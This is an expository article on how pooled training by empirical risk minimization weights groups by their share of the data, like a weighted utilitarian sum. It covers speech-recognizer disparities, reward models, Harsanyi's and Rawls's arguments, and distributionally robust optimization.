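# Empirical risk minimization as utilitarian aggregation weighted by data share

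## Pooled training, group risk and welfare functions

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard way to train a machine-learning model. The trainer picks a numerical measure of how wrong the model's output is on each example, then searches for the parameters that minimize the average of this measure over the training data. When the examples come from several groups of people, each group's average error counts in proportion to its share of the data. This average has the same form as the weighted utilitarian sum in moral philosophy and economics, which scores a state of society by adding up its members' well-being after multiplying each person's by a weight. People disagree about whether the similarity has any moral meaning.

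### Loss, risk and data shares

The measure of wrongness is the loss, written ℓ(θ; z). Here θ stands for the model's parameters and z for one example, such as a recording together with its correct transcript. The risk R(θ) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source as the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly, because it refers to examples that nobody has collected, so the trainer works with the empirical risk, the average loss on the n examples in hand:

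R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; z_i)

ERM chooses the θ with the lowest R̂(θ). *To Pool or Not To Pool* (Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) describes the resulting model as a proxy for the one with the lowest true risk. The proxy is good when there are many examples and poor when there are few, which suggests a problem for small groups.

Now let the data come from K groups, with n_k examples from group k. The group's data share is α_k = n_k/n. Its group risk R_k(θ) is the expected loss of the model on data from that group alone. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write the source of the data as a mixture, P = Σ_k α_k P_k: to draw an example from P is to pick group k with probability α_k and then to draw from that group's own distribution P_k. The risk splits in the same way:

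R(θ) = Σ_k α_k R_k(θ)

Pooled training is ERM on such a mixture, with one set of parameters for all the groups. Each group's loss is weighted by its share of the data even if the trainer does not know that the groups exist. Hashimoto and colleagues, for example, assume that the operator of an online service knows neither who belongs to which group nor how large the groups are.

A group's population share is the fraction of the affected people who belong to it, which may differ from its data share. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write α for a group's allocation in the dataset and γ for its prevalence in the population, so the population risk is Σ_k γ_k R_k. Pooled training minimizes an estimate of this risk only if the dataset mirrors the population, but datasets often come from whatever recordings or texts were easy to get.

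### One recognizer, two accents

Hashimoto and colleagues open with a speech recognizer that serves millions of users, has high overall accuracy and makes systematically more errors on minority accents. A toy version shows the mechanism. Suppose that the recognizer has a single adjustable number θ, the point on some acoustic scale at which it switches from transcribing one vowel to transcribing another. Speakers of accent A get the best results at θ = −1 and speakers of accent B at θ = +1, and a speaker's loss is the squared distance between θ and the best point for that accent. Accent A supplies 90 percent of the recordings. The pooled risk is then

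0.9(θ + 1)² + 0.1(θ − 1)²

which is lowest at θ = −0.8. At that setting accent A has a risk of 0.04 and accent B a risk of 3.24, while the average is a modest 0.36. Hashimoto and colleagues call this pattern representation disparity: low average loss together with high loss for a group that has a small data share. The trainer in the example never chose to favor accent A. The minimizer is just the average of the two best points, weighted by data share.

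With a separate recognizer for each accent, both risks would be zero, so the conflict comes entirely from sharing θ. In 2018, Cynthia Dwork and others proposed a measure of the added risk from sharing, called the cost of coupling. It is the largest gap, over all possible sets of group distributions, between the total risk of the best shared model and the total risk of the best separate models. For the two accents above, counting each group once, the best shared setting is θ = 0, with a total risk of 2, compared with 0 for separate settings.

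Real recognizers have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, which gives them plenty of room to fit several groups at once. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) compared one model for 19 African languages with 19 separate models. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and inserted words as a percentage of the words spoken. The shared model averaged 32.5, against 31.5 for the separate models, and was significantly worse on 11 languages and better on 2. When they trained the shared model four times longer, the error on Tigrinya, one of the languages with more data, fell from 40.5 to 36.7, while the error on Acholi, which has less, rose from 33.1 to 35.0. The team trained each model only once, so a difference of a point or two in one language may be luck. The study also covers languages rather than accents, but dialects seem to behave similarly. In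 *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning* (2025), a recognizer trained on pooled Arabic dialects came close to the dialect-specific ones. *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) takes an approach between full sharing and full separation, giving each accent its own small adapter on top of a common model.

So the loss from pooling can be small, but the gaps between groups in released systems are large. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 speech recognizers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of accented English and measured the gap in each set between a standard accent and the accent with the highest error. The average gap across systems ranged from 9 points of word error rate (Irish against southern British English) to 26 (Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US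 English), and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Choosing the highest-error accent in each set maximizes the measured gap. The team did not measure how much of each accent the developers had trained on, so the figures establish the disparity but not its cause. They do show that a system's average accuracy reveals little about its accuracy for a particular group. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), which tested fourteen accents, also found that the best and worst accents were more than 10 points apart for several models, and that the size of the gap did not follow the model's average accuracy.

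### Preference data and reward models

Language models undergo a further stage of training on preference data. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such marks into something a trainer can minimize, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y a score r(y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y to y′ at

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

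Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. A reward model is a neural network that outputs such a score for any prompt x and response y. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out, the developer fits it by minimizing the logistic loss

Σ log(1 + exp(−(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))))

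over every comparison that anyone made, where y⁺ is the response that the person chose and y⁻ the one passed over. The loss on a single comparison is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2.

This is also ERM, with comparisons as the examples and groups of annotators as the groups. Suppose 90 percent of the comparisons between two responses to a prompt come from people who prefer y, and the other 10 percent come from people who prefer y′. The loss is lowest when the score of y exceeds that of y′ by ln 9, about 2.2, because the predicted probability that y is preferred is then 90 percent. If the two groups contributed equally, the scores would be equal. The scores cannot represent the disagreement between the groups. Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual practice treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one common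 truth. They also relate the fitted scores to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The annotators' comparisons therefore shape the language model only through that single score.

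### Welfare functions over groups

A welfare function takes the welfare of each person or group and returns one number by which a planner can rank outcomes. The weighted utilitarian sum is Σ_k λ_k U_k, where U_k is the average welfare of group k and λ_k is its welfare weight, or how much the planner counts that group. If welfare is minus the loss and the welfare weights equal the data shares, this sum is the pooled risk with its sign reversed. But a group's data share, population share and welfare weight can all differ. Speakers of accent A might supply 90 percent of the recordings and make up 70 percent of the users, while a planner might want to count the two accents equally. The welfare weight is a moral choice, whereas the data and population shares are matters of fact.

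Maximin is the rule of making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Hashimoto and colleagues take it from the political philosopher John Rawls and apply it by treating predictive accuracy as a resource to share out. In the two-accent example, it selects θ = 0, where both groups have a risk of 1. This greatly benefits accent B but raises the average risk from 0.36 to 1.

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, places the two rules at the ends of one family, the power mean. Applied to group risks it reads

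M_p = (Σ_k w_k R_k^p)^(1/p)

with positive weights w_k that add up to one and with lower values better. At p = 1 it is the weighted average. As p grows, high risks dominate the total, and in the limit p → ∞ only the highest group risk counts. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the two accents fare as follows.

| Objective | Best θ | Risk, accent A | Risk, accent B | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
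| p = 1 (utilitarian) | −0.80 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| p = 2 | −0.35 | 0.42 | 1.82 | 0.56 |
| p → ∞ (maximin) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cousins derives this family from conditions that welfare economists commonly impose, together with two of his own that fix the scale. The common conditions include that raising one group's risk must raise the total, and that a group with the same risk under two options must not affect how the options rank. A fairness condition then restricts p to values of 1 or more by requiring that bringing the groups' risks closer together around the same average never makes the total worse. He calls the aggregate of risks malfare, because minimizing it generally differs from maximizing a welfare function of minus the loss. The conditions apply to nonnegative numbers, but squared error and the logistic loss have no upper limit, so adding a constant to minus the loss cannot make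 it nonnegative everywhere. The two ends of the family avoid this problem because they are also defined for negative numbers.

All these rules compare the welfare of different people, but they require different kinds of comparison. A utilitarian sum requires a common unit, so that a gain to one person can be judged twice as large as a loss to another. It does not require knowing who started out better off, because adding a constant to one person's welfare raises the total equally for every option. Maximin requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. Power means between these two require a common unit and a common zero.

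Loss is measured in the same unit for everybody, but the same loss can harm people to different degrees. A word error rate of 20 percent does more harm to a person who dictates because she cannot type than to one who dictates shopping lists. Reward scores are also hard to compare between people. The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so their zero is arbitrary, and the size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose. A person who cares a great deal but answers erratically produces the same small gap between two scores as a person who hardly cares. Treating the scores as welfare therefore requires assuming that consistency of choice measures strength of interest.

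People who accept this arithmetic interpret the weighted average in three ways. Some hold that minimizing pooled loss amounts to a welfare judgment, with the data shares as welfare weights. Others, including Hashimoto and colleagues, think it is a bad judgment and would replace the sum with something closer to maximin. On the third view, to which Rolf and colleagues come closest, a data share measures how much evidence the trainer has about a group and has no moral weight. People who hold these views disagree about whether loss tracks welfare, when the weights affect the trained model at all, whether a small group's error grows as the developer retrains the model, and whether choosing a data mixture means choosing whose interests count.

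## The case that averaging loss is a weighted utilitarian sum

The claim that minimizing pooled loss amounts to a welfare judgment starts from an identity. Take the average loss over n examples and sort the examples by group. Each example belongs to exactly one group, so the sum splits without remainder:

R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; z_i) = Σ_k (n_k/n) · [(1/n_k) Σ_{i in group k} ℓ(θ; z_i)] = Σ_k α_k R̂_k(θ)

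The bracket is the measured group risk R̂_k, the average loss on the n_k examples that group k supplied. Now let W_k(θ) = −R̂_k(θ) stand for the group's welfare. Whatever θ minimizes the average loss also maximizes

Σ_k α_k W_k(θ)

which is a weighted utilitarian sum with each welfare weight λ_k equal to the data share α_k.

The algebra holds for any model, any loss function and any way of dividing the examples into groups. If a trainer groups the same recordings by age or microphone instead of accent, the weights are those groups' shares of the data. Whatever the grouping, every example has the same weight, 1/n, so a speaker who records 500 sentences counts 500 times as much as one who records a single sentence.

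One argument for weighting groups by size is that splitting a group does not by itself change the total. Suppose a dialectologist divides accent B into a northern and a southern variety, and the recognizer does equally badly on both. The size weights of the two varieties add up to accent B's old weight, so the total stays the same. If every named group had equal weight instead, the split alone would raise accent B's weight from 1/2 to 2/3. Cousins allows weights in his welfare functions partly for this reason. When the true group sizes are unknown, he uses the groups' sample frequencies instead, which gives the formula above.

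### The balance at the minimum

At a minimum of a smooth loss, no small change of θ lowers the average, so the weighted gradients cancel:

Σ_k α_k ∇R̂_k(θ) = 0

The gradient ∇R̂_k points in the direction in which group k's risk rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers that risk. The gradient is large when a small change in the parameters would help the group a lot. Averaging the loss weights each group's gradient by its data share, and training settles where the weighted gradients sum to zero.

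In the two-accent recognizer, accent A has its best setting at −1 and a 0.9 share of the data, and accent B has its best setting at +1 and a 0.1 share. The average loss is lowest at θ = −0.8. There, accent A's risk has a slope of 2(−0.8 + 1) = 0.4, and accent B's has a slope of 2(−0.8 − 1) = −3.6. Multiplying these slopes by the shares gives 0.36 and −0.36.

If the trainer moves θ slightly to the right, accent B's risk falls nine times as fast as accent A's rises, but the average does not improve. It improves only when the gain to accent B is more than nine times the loss to accent A. An economist who saw a planner stop at this point would infer that the planner gives accent A's average welfare nine times the weight of accent B's.

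The shares also weight the pulls on the parameters before training reaches a minimum, so this interpretation covers training runs that stop early, as most large ones do. Each step of neural network training draws a small random batch of data and moves the parameters slightly against the gradient of the batch's loss. If the batches are drawn evenly from the pooled data, the expected step is −η Σ_k α_k ∇R̂_k, where η is the step size.

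### How the loss function uses the shares

If two groups' best parameter values differ by 2, minimizing average squared loss leaves group k with a risk of 4(1 − α_k)², where α_k is its share of the data. Doubling a group's share from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers its risk from 3.24 to 2.56. The ratio of the two groups' risks is the inverse square of the ratio of their shares, so if one group has nine times as much data as the other, the smaller group's risk is 81 times as high.

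Absolute loss, the plain distance between θ and the speaker's best setting, turns the same shares into a different outcome. Between −1 and +1 the average loss is

0.9(θ + 1) + 0.1(1 − θ) = 1 + 0.8θ

and it keeps falling until θ = −1. Accent A then has a risk of 0 and accent B a risk of 2, so the majority takes everything. Under squared loss, a group's pull weakens as the model approaches its best setting, and at some point the minority's pull is enough to stop the movement. Under absolute loss the pull has the same strength at every distance, and 0.9 beats 0.1 all the way. A majority of 51 percent would win just as completely. At exactly 50 percent, all settings between the two accents tie.

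Raising the distance to a higher power has the opposite effect, because long distances then dominate the sum. The table gives the best θ for three loss functions.

| Loss on one example | Best θ, shares 0.9 and 0.1 | Best θ, shares 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Distance squared | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| Distance to the fourth power | −0.35 | −0.07 |

The weights are the same within each column. A group's share of the data sets how much its loss counts, but how that weighting affects the model depends on the loss function.

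The power mean with p = 2 also selects −0.35 for the two accents when the risks are squared distances. The fourth power of a distance is the square of its square, so a plain utilitarian sum of fourth-power losses chooses the same model as an inequality-averse aggregate of squared-distance losses. The match is exact here because all speakers of an accent share one best setting. Anyone who calls ERM utilitarian is therefore also claiming that the chosen loss, and not its square or square root, measures how badly off a speaker is.

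### Harsanyi's theorem

The identity does not explain why a planner should add up welfares in the first place, when she could multiply them or look only at the lowest. The best-known answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered prospects, which are gambles over possible states of society with known probabilities. His premises are these:

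1. Each person ranks prospects in accordance with the axioms of expected utility. A number called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility then represents the person's ranking, and a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.
2. The social ranking obeys the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too.

Harsanyi took the axioms from the economist Jacob Marschak. They require a ranking that covers all prospects and has no jumps. They also require that replacing one part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the whole gamble equally good, and Harsanyi regarded this last axiom as decisive. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* uses a stronger third premise, that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall.

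The three premises imply that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. By the third premise, the social value of a prospect depends only on the list of individual utilities it gives, so it can be written as f(u_1, …, u_N). If two prospects are mixed with probabilities p and 1 − p, each person's utility for the mixture is the average of her utilities for the two prospects, weighted by p and 1 − p. By the second premise, the social value of the mixture is the same weighted average of the two social values. So f of a weighted average always equals the weighted average of the f's, and only weighted sums plus a constant have this property.

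For example, a developer could release a recognizer that gives one speaker a utility of 1 and another speaker 0, a recognizer that does the reverse, or a compromise that gives each of them 0.5. Both speakers are indifferent between the compromise and a fair coin toss between the two unequal recognizers, so Harsanyi's premises require the planner to be indifferent as well. A planner who scored each outcome by its worst-off member would value the toss at 0 and the compromise at 0.5. Anyone who agrees with her has to give up the second premise or the third.

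The theorem applies to training if each accent group is treated as one individual whose utility is minus its risk. Choosing at random between two recognizers then gives each group the average of its risks under the two, as expected utility requires. A planner who accepts the theorem's premises must rank recognizers by some weighted sum of these utilities, and minus the pooled risk is one such sum.

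The theorem does not determine the relative weights, as Harsanyi grants in a note on the postulates for an additive welfare function. He adds that further postulates could settle them only as far as people's utilities can be compared on an objective basis. Even ruling out negative weights takes one more postulate. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* also notes that the original result allows some people's utilities to count for more than others'.

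In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi held that a person judges impartially if she chooses as though she had an equal chance of being in anyone's place, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Her expected utility is then the unweighted average of everyone's utility. Similarly, the average loss is the expected loss of someone who has an equal chance of being any recording in the dataset. The two averages give groups the same weights only if each group's share of the data matches its share of the population.

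When a trainer sets no weights, the data shares n_k/n become the weights by default. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study how to train one model for people who disagree. Their model represents welfare weights separately from the distribution of people and questions in the training data. They cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of utilities. This fits the theorem, which supports summing utilities but doesn't determine the weights. In their view, RLHF on pooled comparisons largely sidesteps the question of how to combine people's preferences.

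The meaning of a weight is uncertain in Harsanyi's setting. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no natural unit, because multiplying it by ten changes none of the person's choices. A weight of 0.9 on the original utility and a weight of 0.09 on the multiplied one produce the same social ranking. Mononen notes in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that critics have concluded the weights are not meaningful, since nobody can separate them from the utilities. ERM avoids this problem by measuring everyone with the same loss function, so the data shares are definite weights, but only relative to a unit that the trainer chose.

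The economist Amartya Sen objected more broadly that Harsanyi's theorem is hardly relevant to social ethics. The usual reason for doubt is that its utilities come from choices between gambles, and a number that predicts how a person gambles may not measure how well her life goes. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2016) partly defends Harsanyi against Sen but does not establish equal weights. If Sen is right, the theorem supports pooled training even less, because minus the loss would have to match both each person's attitude to risk and her well-being.

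### Accuracy and average scores as welfare functions

Accuracy, the fraction of predictions that are right, is also an average, so the same reading applies to it. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) lists the assumptions needed to treat accuracy as a social welfare function. People must all benefit equally from correct predictions about themselves and care only about whether the prediction is correct. Decisions must follow directly from predictions, and everyone must have the same weight. Rosenfeld and Xu conclude that an unweighted average is itself a statement about how value should be distributed. They treat accuracy as a scarce resource, and choosing a classifier as choosing which users receive correct predictions.

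The list also shows how many assumptions the identity requires, and several of them fail in an example from Rosenfeld and Xu. A school trains a model to predict which students would pass an exit exam if they received extra help, and uses the predictions to decide whom to admit to the program. The model can be highly accurate without measuring how much each student would benefit from passing. Some of the students it selects may not want to take part. To allow for unequal benefits, Rosenfeld and Xu multiply each person's correctness by v, the value of a correct prediction to that person. The objective is still a sum, but a group's weight no longer depends only on its share of the data. Users also have a reason to overstate their v, since only they know it.

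*Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) applies this reading to testing, where researchers rank search engines and recommender systems by their average score over a sample of requests. Diaz equates this practice with average utilitarianism, which he describes as well aligned with ERM, and warns that over-represented groups can dominate the result. If one system gives three users scores of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives each of them 0.3, the average favors the first. When Diaz instead ranked existing systems by comparing their worst-served users first, then the next worst, and so on, one system fell from 6th place to 36th and another rose from 25th to 11th. Some of this movement may be chance, because a ranking that depends on a few bad cases is noisier than an average, but shifts this large make it hard to regard averaging as neutral.

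Diaz's discussion also shows that evaluators must choose what to average over before they apply any weights. Counting every request, including repeats, can give a common search thousands of times the weight of a rare one, while counting each distinct request once weights them equally. Language-model trainers face a similar choice, since averaging the loss over words gives long documents more weight than averaging it over documents does. A group's data share therefore depends on what the trainer counts as one example.

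### Working backward from a classifier to welfare weights

In the most formal version of the case, *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) work backward from a trained classifier to the welfare weights that would justify its decisions. They treat predictions as allocations of something desirable, such as a loan. A planner has a budget B of this good and gives person i an amount h_i to maximize Σ_i w_i u(x_i, h_i), where x_i describes the person, u is a utility that rises with h_i at a diminishing rate, and w_i is the person's weight. Their Proposition 1 is that for any set of classifications that solves a loss-minimization task, there are weights, adding up to one, for which the planner chooses exactly that allocation.

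The proof uses a standard condition from economics, that w_i m_i is the same for everybody at the planner's optimum. Here m_i is person i's marginal utility, the gain from a little more of the good. If the products differed, moving a little of the good from one person to another would increase the weighted sum of utilities. The weights are therefore w_i = c/m_i for a constant c. Suppose utility is the square root of the amount, and a classifier gives one applicant 4 units and another 1 unit. Their marginal utilities are 1/4 and 1/2, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The applicant who received more has the larger weight because a planner with equal weights would have split the good evenly.

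This proposition does not show that data shares are welfare weights. The proof derives its weights from the allocation and the utility function, without using the data shares or the fact that the classifier minimizes a loss. The same steps would find weights for a randomly drawn allocation, or for a classifier that maximized its errors. Hu and Chen even write maximin as a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on whoever is worst off and 0 on everyone else. When the weights can depend on the outcome, requiring a weighted sum rules out very little.

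The result weakens further when the classifier can only approve or reject, which is the usual case. Hu and Chen then replace marginal utility with Δu, the gain from approval, and state that the proof carries over. But if w_i Δu_i is the same for every applicant, each approval adds the same amount to the planner's total. The classifier's decisions are then optimal for her, but so is any other way of approving B people.

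*Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (Hu and Chen, 2018), an earlier workshop paper, avoids this problem by making the weights follow the classifier's scores. The planner must prefer applicant i to applicant j whenever i has the higher score. The implied weight is then the product of two factors, one that rises with the score and one proportional to 1/Δu, so if a loan does a poor applicant four times as much good as a rich one with the same score, the rich applicant needs four times the weight. These weights show what a person would have to believe about whose welfare matters in order to defend the classifier's lending decisions as the best possible ones. Economists do the same with existing social policies when they work out the weights those policies imply.

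For the two accents, this backward method starts from the trained setting θ = −0.8 and finds the weights on the accents that would make it a planner's best choice. If welfare is minus the squared distance, the weights are 9 to 1, which are the data shares. If welfare is minus the fourth power of the distance, the weights must satisfy λ_A · 0.2³ = λ_B · 1.8³, so they are 729 to 1. If welfare is minus the plain distance, the weights must be equal, and then every setting between the accents is as good as −0.8. The implied weights therefore depend on how speakers' welfare varies with the model's errors. They match the data shares only if welfare is minus the loss that the trainer minimized, up to a common scale and a constant.

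The identity gives specific weights but requires assuming that welfare is minus the training loss. Hu and Chen drop this assumption and base utility on what people receive, but then data shares no longer appear.

### The same formula from other motives

The view describes the objective, and its defenders do not claim that anyone intended it to be utilitarian. Hu and Chen write of computer scientists "unwittingly cast as partial social planners", and Diaz, like Rosenfeld and Xu, describes the values in averaging as implicit. A statistician or a company can also arrive at the same formula without comparing the speakers' interests. The mean minimizes the average squared distance to a set of points, so a statistician who only wants to estimate the average best setting across the recordings also gets −0.8. A company that loses a fixed amount of money for each unit of error would minimize the same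 sum, and Diaz notes that average utility often goes together with total revenue.

A defender can reply that the trainer's motive makes no difference to the speakers. At −0.8, a further small change would help accent B nine times as much as it would hurt accent A, and the trainer doesn't make it, whether the aim was estimation, revenue or the greatest total welfare. This is a reasonable point about effects, but it doesn't show that the trainer believes nine to one is the right rate, or that the rate is right. Hu and Chen call their mapping a "descriptive mathematical link" and treat the moral reasoning as work still to do. Someone who finds the rate indefensible can accept the whole description and still object to the objective.

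## The case that the sum fails small groups and should be replaced

Critics can accept that pooled training maximizes a weighted utilitarian sum and object to it for that reason. Their objection starts with how it trades risk between the two accents, at nine points for accent B against one for accent A. For a group with a 1 percent share of the data, the rate is 99 to one. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, minority groups contribute less to the training objective and so tend to have higher loss.

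A utilitarian can answer that the sum does not discount any individual, since every recording has the same weight and accent B's total is small only because few people speak with that accent. The critics reply that two people may use the same service equally often and need it equally badly, yet one of them gets a much worse recognizer because few other users talk like her. Hashimoto and colleagues treat this as a question of distributive justice and adopt the maximin standard, which Rawls applied to society as the difference principle. Rawls also thought such an arrangement would be stable, because the people at the bottom have reason to consent to it and help maintain it. Stability matters to a service that retrains on its users' data, because badly served users may leave.

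### Less than a proportional share

A critic might ask for less than Rawls did, only that a group with 30 percent of the people get its way in 30 percent of the disputes. Averaging does not deliver even this. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. One team proposed using the data to build a single model that could decide new cases for everybody, by fitting a linear model to each person's answers and averaging the parameters. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyzes this proposal for a population made up of a majority and a minority, each with uniform preferences.

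This setting represents each group's preferences and each possible outcome as an arrow of length 1. Of two outcomes, a group prefers the one whose arrow points closer to the direction of its own. The averaged model is the mean of the two groups' arrows, weighted by group size, so it points between them and closer to the majority's.

Opposed arrows cancel when averaged, and what remains points the majority's way, so a minority can win a smaller share of the disputed decisions than its share of the data. Suppose the arrows lie in a plane and the differences between outcomes point in every direction equally often. The minority's share of the disputed decisions is then the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. A 30 percent minority whose arrow is 60 degrees from the majority's wins 28 percent of the disputes. At 120 degrees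 it wins 21 percent, and at 170 degrees, where the groups disagree about nearly everything, it wins 4 percent. Feffer's summary of the paper describes the same pattern. Concessions to a 30 percent minority stay close to 30 percent if the groups nearly agree and may fall close to zero if they are almost diametrically opposed.

These figures assume that both groups report honestly. If the groups can misreport, the majority may be able to exaggerate just enough to offset the minority's report. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of reports that neither group would want to change, the majority wins every dispute. Such an equilibrium exists only if the majority is sufficiently larger than the minority and their preferences are sufficiently close.

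Pooled training fits one model to everyone's answers at once, which differs slightly from averaging people's fitted parameters. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) includes a test of such a model. The test used 100 rounds of choices based on Moral Machine data, each with 100 options selected for strong disagreement. The combined model performed much like approval voting, which picks the option with the most approvals. Five voting rules designed for proportionality produced a much lower Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and higher satisfaction at the 25th percentile. The result fits the two-group theory, although the choice of rule matters most for contentious options like these.

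### What protecting the minority costs

In the two-accent example, replacing the sum lowers the risk for accent B but raises the average risk. The average is 0.36 under pooled training (θ = −0.80), 0.56 under the power mean with p = 2 (θ ≈ −0.35), and 1 under maximin (θ = 0).

The first part of the move helps accent B much more, relative to the increase in average risk, than the rest does. With p = 2, accent B gets 63 percent of the improvement it would get under maximin, with 32 percent of the increase in average risk. Moving the rest of the way, from −0.35 to 0, lowers the risk of each accent B speaker by another 0.82 and raises that of each accent A speaker by 0.58. Among 90 speakers of accent A and 10 of accent B, this adds 52 points of risk for accent A and removes 8 for accent B.

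Harsanyi thought that trades of this kind refute maximin. Rawls had asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their position in society, and argued that they would use maximin, comparing principles only by the worst position under each. Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that the rule leads to absurd decisions. In one example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so a person who looks only at the worst outcome has to take the dull job. Harsanyi argued that no sensible person chooses like this in daily life, and he saw no reason to do so when choosing principles for society. He thought people who do not know their positions should instead follow his equal-chance argument, which leads back to the average.

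Harsanyi's second charge is that Rawls's theory forces us to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who enjoys good fortune, including good health. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. The difference principle favors the cancer patient, who is worse off, even if the drug would give him only a few more months.

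The same thing can happen to a speech recognizer. Suppose a third group of speakers uses phone lines so bad that their risk, 5 + (θ − 0.5)², cannot fall below 5. They are the worst-off group, so maximin now moves θ from 0 to 0.5. Their risk falls from 5.25 to 5, while accent A's rises from 1 to 2.25. A developer could avoid this by comparing each group's risk with the lowest risk that group could reach with its own recognizer, but then the rule would no longer protect whoever is worst off.

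Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their case against the sum is open to the standard criticisms of Rawls, including extreme risk aversion, and they do not try to settle the debate. They also list Harsanyi's alternative, a utilitarian sum with diminishing returns. In the two-accent example, a utilitarian who believes that harm grows with the fourth power of the distance chooses −0.35, as the p = 2 power mean does. She can support substantial protection for accent B without giving up the sum, but she cannot support full maximin when it gives the worst-off a small gain and others a large loss.

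Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls leaves probabilities out to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. He therefore denies that their disagreement is a technical one about decision theory. If he is right, examples about flights do not settle it, because Rawlsians never claimed that maximin is a good rule for ordinary gambles.

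### Protecting groups that nobody has labeled

Maximin requires knowing each person's group, and the operators whom Hashimoto and colleagues have in mind do not know it. Their replacement is distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the worst average loss over a set of reweightings of the data. Write P for the distribution of the data and Q for a reweighted version of it. The objective is

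R_dro(θ; r) = max E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r

where D(Q‖P) = E_P[(q/p − 1)²] is the chi-square divergence. Here q/p is the factor by which the reweighting multiplies an example's weight, so D is zero if nothing changes and grows as Q concentrates on fewer examples. The number r, called the radius, limits how far the weights can move.

Focusing entirely on group k is itself a reweighting of the data. If r is large enough to allow it, the worst case must be at least as bad as that group's risk. Hashimoto and colleagues state the bound as

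R_k(θ) ≤ R_dro(θ; r_k), with r_k = (1/α_k − 1)²

which gives a radius of (10 − 1)² = 81 for a group with a 10 percent share. Lowering R_dro therefore lowers a ceiling on that group's risk, even though the trainer has no idea who belongs to it.

This radius is larger than necessary. If a group has 10 percent of the data and its examples look unlike anyone else's, shifting all the weight to them multiplies their weight by 10 and everyone else's by 0, and the divergence is 0.1 · 9² + 0.9 · 1² = 9. Overlap between groups only reduces it. In general a radius of 1/α_k − 1 is enough, and the squared version exceeds it for any group with less than half the data. A radius r lets the worst case concentrate on any 1/(1 + r) of the data, which is a tenth when r = 9 and about 1.2 percent when r = 81. A trainer who uses the larger radius to protect every group of 10 percent therefore also guards against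 much smaller pockets of high loss.

Maximizing over all reweightings sounds impractical, but the problem has an equivalent form with a single extra number η:

R_dro(θ; r) = min over η of √(1 + r) · √(E[(ℓ(θ; Z) − η)₊²]) + η

(t)₊ means t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, so an example with a loss below η contributes nothing to the expectation, and an example with a loss above η contributes the square of the excess. (Hashimoto and colleagues use 2r in place of r under the first root, which still gives an upper bound.) They train by fixing η, minimizing the average of (ℓ − η)₊² with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and then searching for the best η. This requires only a small change to existing training methods.

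In the two-accent example, increasing the radius r moves the result from ERM to maximin. At r = 0 the method is ERM, and θ = −0.80. At r = 1 the worst case can raise accent B's weight from 0.1 to 0.4, which moves the best setting to −0.20. From about r = 1.8 upward, the worst case can give accent B half the weight, which yields the maximin setting of 0. The match with maximin is exact because everyone within an accent has the same loss, but real groups contain easy and hard examples. If a group with low average loss has a small tail of very bad cases, DRO may mainly reduce the losses in that tail, and the upper bound it minimizes may be far above any group's actual risk.

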